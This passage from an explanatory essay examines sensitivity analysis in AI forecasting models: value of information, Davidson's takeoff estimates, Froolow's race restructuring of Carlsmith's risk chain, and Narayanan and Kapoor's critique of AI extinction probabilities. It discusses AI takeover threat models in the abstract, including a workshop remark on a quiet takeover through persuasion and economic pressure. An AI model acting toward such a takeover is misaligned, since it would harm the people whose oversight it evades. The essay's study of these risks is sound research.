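| Delay multiplier | 7% | 13 | 2% | 18% |

Knowing the delay multiplier exactly would barely narrow the forecast, but knowing exactly how much research is needed would reduce the uncertainty in the wait to less than a factor of four.

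The last two columns use the wait in years instead of its logarithm. On this scale, the first-order indices add up to only 56%, because the inputs interact. Doubling the delay multiplier adds one year to a one-year wait and 100 years to a 100-year wait, so its effect in years depends on the other inputs. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved. Both scales are valid, so a modeller who publishes variance shares should say which one they used.

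### A different question, a different ranking

The ranking can also change if the forecast is the probability of passing a threshold. Suppose a wait with a median of about 10 years depends on two uncertain inputs. Ordinary progress gives it a lognormal spread of 0.15 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.4. There is also a 1% chance of a breakthrough that divides the wait by ten. Ordinary progress accounts for 69% of the log variance and the breakthrough for 31%.

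The chance of arrival within three years is 1.02%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a breakthrough. Without one, the chance is 0.02%. Learning the exact pace of ordinary progress would almost always leave the forecast at about 1%. Learning whether a breakthrough was coming would move it to nearly 100% or nearly zero, even though the breakthrough input accounts for less than a third of the variance.

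Value of information, the calculation behind Froolow's faulty-wiring example, measures how much learning an input's value would improve a particular decision. Suppose a $100 million programme would prevent a $5 billion loss if AI arrived within three years. At a probability of 1.02%, the expected loss is $51 million, so the programme isn't worth buying.

A government that could learn whether a breakthrough was coming would buy the programme only if one was. The government's expected cost would fall to about $2 million, so the information is worth about $49 million. Knowing the exact pace of ordinary progress is worth only about $1 million, because it would rarely change the decision. If the programme cost $10 million, the government should buy it straight away. Information about the breakthrough would then be worth about $9 million, and information about ordinary progress almost nothing.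 These figures are upper limits on what to spend on research, since real studies rarely settle a question.

### Replacing the equations

All the methods so far leave the model's form unchanged. To test the form, a modeller has to build another version and compare the results. Davidson's account of how he reached his takeoff estimate is an informal test of this kind, because it gives the length of takeoff he estimated at each stage.

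| Version of the model | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with no AI automation | 8 years |
| More detailed model of human investment, with extra bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI automates research and other work | 5 years |
| Inputs drawn from distributions, without impossible combinations | 4 years |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

Changing the equations raised the estimate by four years and then lowered it by seven. Replacing single values with distributions lowered it by another two. The size of each shift depends on the order in which Davidson made the changes, but a ranking of the finished model's parameters would not show any of these shifts.

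Davidson also widened the final distribution by eye, to allow for some kinds of sudden progress and various delays in training and deploying AI that the model leaves out. He lowered the 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3 and raised the 90th from 12.5 to 20, but kept the median at about 3.

### Froolow's race

In a second essay, Froolow tested the structure of Carlsmith's model. Froolow thought people had spent far more effort refining the probabilities in AI risk models than questioning the steps, and wanted to show that a single structural change could matter.

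Carlsmith's chain includes the steps towards catastrophe but not the possibility that something else happens first. If researchers completely solve alignment in 2050, a catastrophe that an unaligned AI would have caused in 2055 never occurs. A nuclear war or a pandemic could also come first. Froolow therefore gave each step a duration as well as a probability, and simulated a race between an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe and a solution to alignment. The inputs came mainly from the survey behind the first essay, and the figures for some other risks came from published estimates.

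To isolate the effect of the new structure, Froolow set the probability of each step to its survey mean and drew only the dates at random. The risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of that probability moved to other disasters, so the total risk of disaster fell by less.

This result depended on using distributions. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. If the model had included the race but used these medians as point estimates, alignment would always have come too late, and timing would have appeared to make no difference. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment first, and drawing dates from the whole survey included their view.

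The new structure can also estimate how delaying AGI affects the risk. Moving its invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the estimated risk, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. Carlsmith's chain can do this only if someone supplies new probabilities for each date.

Froolow didn't claim that the race was a better model in general. The race model treats alignment as one event that removes the risk entirely, and assumes that progress depends on time, though it might depend on money or expertise. Carlsmith's simpler chain makes neither assumption. Some of the survey questions were ambiguous, and none were about catastrophes before 2070. The 6.7% is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but the drop shows that an assumption few people had discussed could change the result by a third.

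Other structural changes would raise the estimate. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued that catastrophe is the default and that people must get several things right to avoid it. Carlsmith's form would therefore seem to overstate the risk if tested only against Froolow's alternative, and to understate it if tested only against Soares's.

### What the rankings inherit from the modeller

A sensitivity ranking depends on the ranges the modeller supplies, and the analysis can't show whether a range is too narrow. In the three-input example, the delay multiplier contributes 7% of the log variance if the modeller assumes it is known to within a factor of 2. If the uncertainty were really a factor of 30, it would contribute 64% and rank first.

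Cotra's range for algorithmic progress excluded the rate that Epoch AI later measured. Testing her range in the shortcut version of her model moves the median only between 2049 and 2053, which is a smaller change than shifting weight between the short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses produces. A tornado chart would therefore have ranked the weights above algorithmic progress and led researchers to the wrong input.

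Missing correlations are also hard to detect from inside a model. The standard Sobol method assumes independent inputs, so the variance shares have no clear meaning when inputs are correlated. Two correlated inputs explain some of the same variance, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Epoch AI's code lets users set correlations between inputs in the Monte Carlo simulation, but users still have to estimate those correlations.

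An interactive version of Carlsmith's model, built in the visual modelling program Analytica, shows the problem on real estimates. It includes the answers of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities gives a median result of 9.15%. The builders also fitted a distribution to the answers on each premise and sampled from the six distributions independently, which gave a median of about 1%. Much of the gap probably comes from ignoring how each person's answers were related, as in Froolow's survey. The builders said the premises were probably correlated but didn't include any correlation in the model.

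Users can represent doubts about the model's form by combining its six-step chain with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of human extinction were wrong and what usually happens when a more capable species arrives. A user who trusts the chain three times as much as these considerations gives it a weight of 3. The weight makes the doubt visible and easy to vary, but choosing it requires another judgement. If the chain gives 5% and the other considerations give 1%, a simple weighted average is 4% with a weight of 3 and 3% with equal weights.

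Some of the most useful criticism of the chain came from readers at a workshop on the model. They said a trillion dollars of damage was an odd intermediate step for a quiet takeover through persuasion and economic pressure. They wanted to split the third premise in two, because the difficulty of building aligned systems and the chance that someone builds a misaligned one are separate questions. They also noticed that the fourth premise covers very different worlds, including some where aligned AI already helps with defence and some where nobody has any warning.

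### Are such probabilities fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Forecasters can't estimate AI risk by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, because nothing similar enough has happened. Astronomers can derive the probability of an asteroid impact from a trusted theory, because they understand how the size of an impact relates to its frequency and effects. No comparable theory exists for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor mention models based on the computation in a human brain as an attempt to derive the probability from theory, but consider those models' assumptions far weaker than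 the ones in asteroid modelling.

That leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A good track record on other questions wouldn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. To tell them apart with 95% confidence, we would need about a hundred million forecasts on events of all kinds using the logarithmic score, or about a trillion using the Brier score, both common measures of accuracy. Someone could therefore overstate rare risks a thousandfold for an entire career without a visible loss of accuracy.

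Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong. Adding a second model doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose how much weight to give each one. They conclude that these probabilities shouldn't be the basis for restricting AI development, because governments need to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree.

Supporters of explicit models accept much of this uncertainty but still favour publishing the steps, because critics can then find a missing one, as Froolow did with timing. Froolow complained that people often quote a risk and hint at a complicated private model that nobody else can examine. The builders of the Analytica version also say that 22 organisations had been deadlocked for decades over how to decommission oil platforms off California. By their account, a shared model turned the discussion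 to specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the organisations then agreed on a plan. Oil platforms are an easier case, because people have removed them before and can measure many of the costs. A model of AI catastrophe may clarify a disagreement without giving anyone the evidence to resolve it.

One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it's hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI would make it worse. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk levels, and the reader replied that this range should include high levels.

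The two sides partly agree. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI risk as research, and they want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, as publishing a model does. They also think policymakers can use forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results or economic effects, because those questions resolve often enough to show which forecasters are good. Their objection applies most strongly to the last steps of a chain like Carlsmith's, where no milestone short of disaster would show whether the probabilities were right. It applies less to the growth rates in compute-based models, which researchers have already checked against five years of data.

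### Tests by outsiders

Modellers are badly placed to find their own blind spots, so Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to stress-test influential models permanently. They would spread this work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it doesn't depend on one funder or one set of assumptions. They name the US National Science Foundation and the research agencies DARPA and IARPA as possible funders.

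Sarma and colleagues would also bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and specialists in complex systems. Forecasters who share a background tend to choose similar equations, so an outsider is more likely to propose a different form. Sarma and colleagues value organised disagreement more than consensus, and want it to show whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. A variance share can't distinguish these kinds of disagreement, so it would count the partly ethical dispute over Carlsmith's last premise like any other uncertainty.

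Their advice on decisions resembles a value-of-information analysis. An official who knows that some event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters should therefore estimate how the result differs under specific choices about investment, strategy or diplomacy. This would require models whose equations include those choices, and many timeline models include few of them.

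Finally, they suggest that governments agree in advance on observations that would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI that can complete without help software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either result would count against the assumptions behind longer timelines, whatever ranges the original modellers chose.
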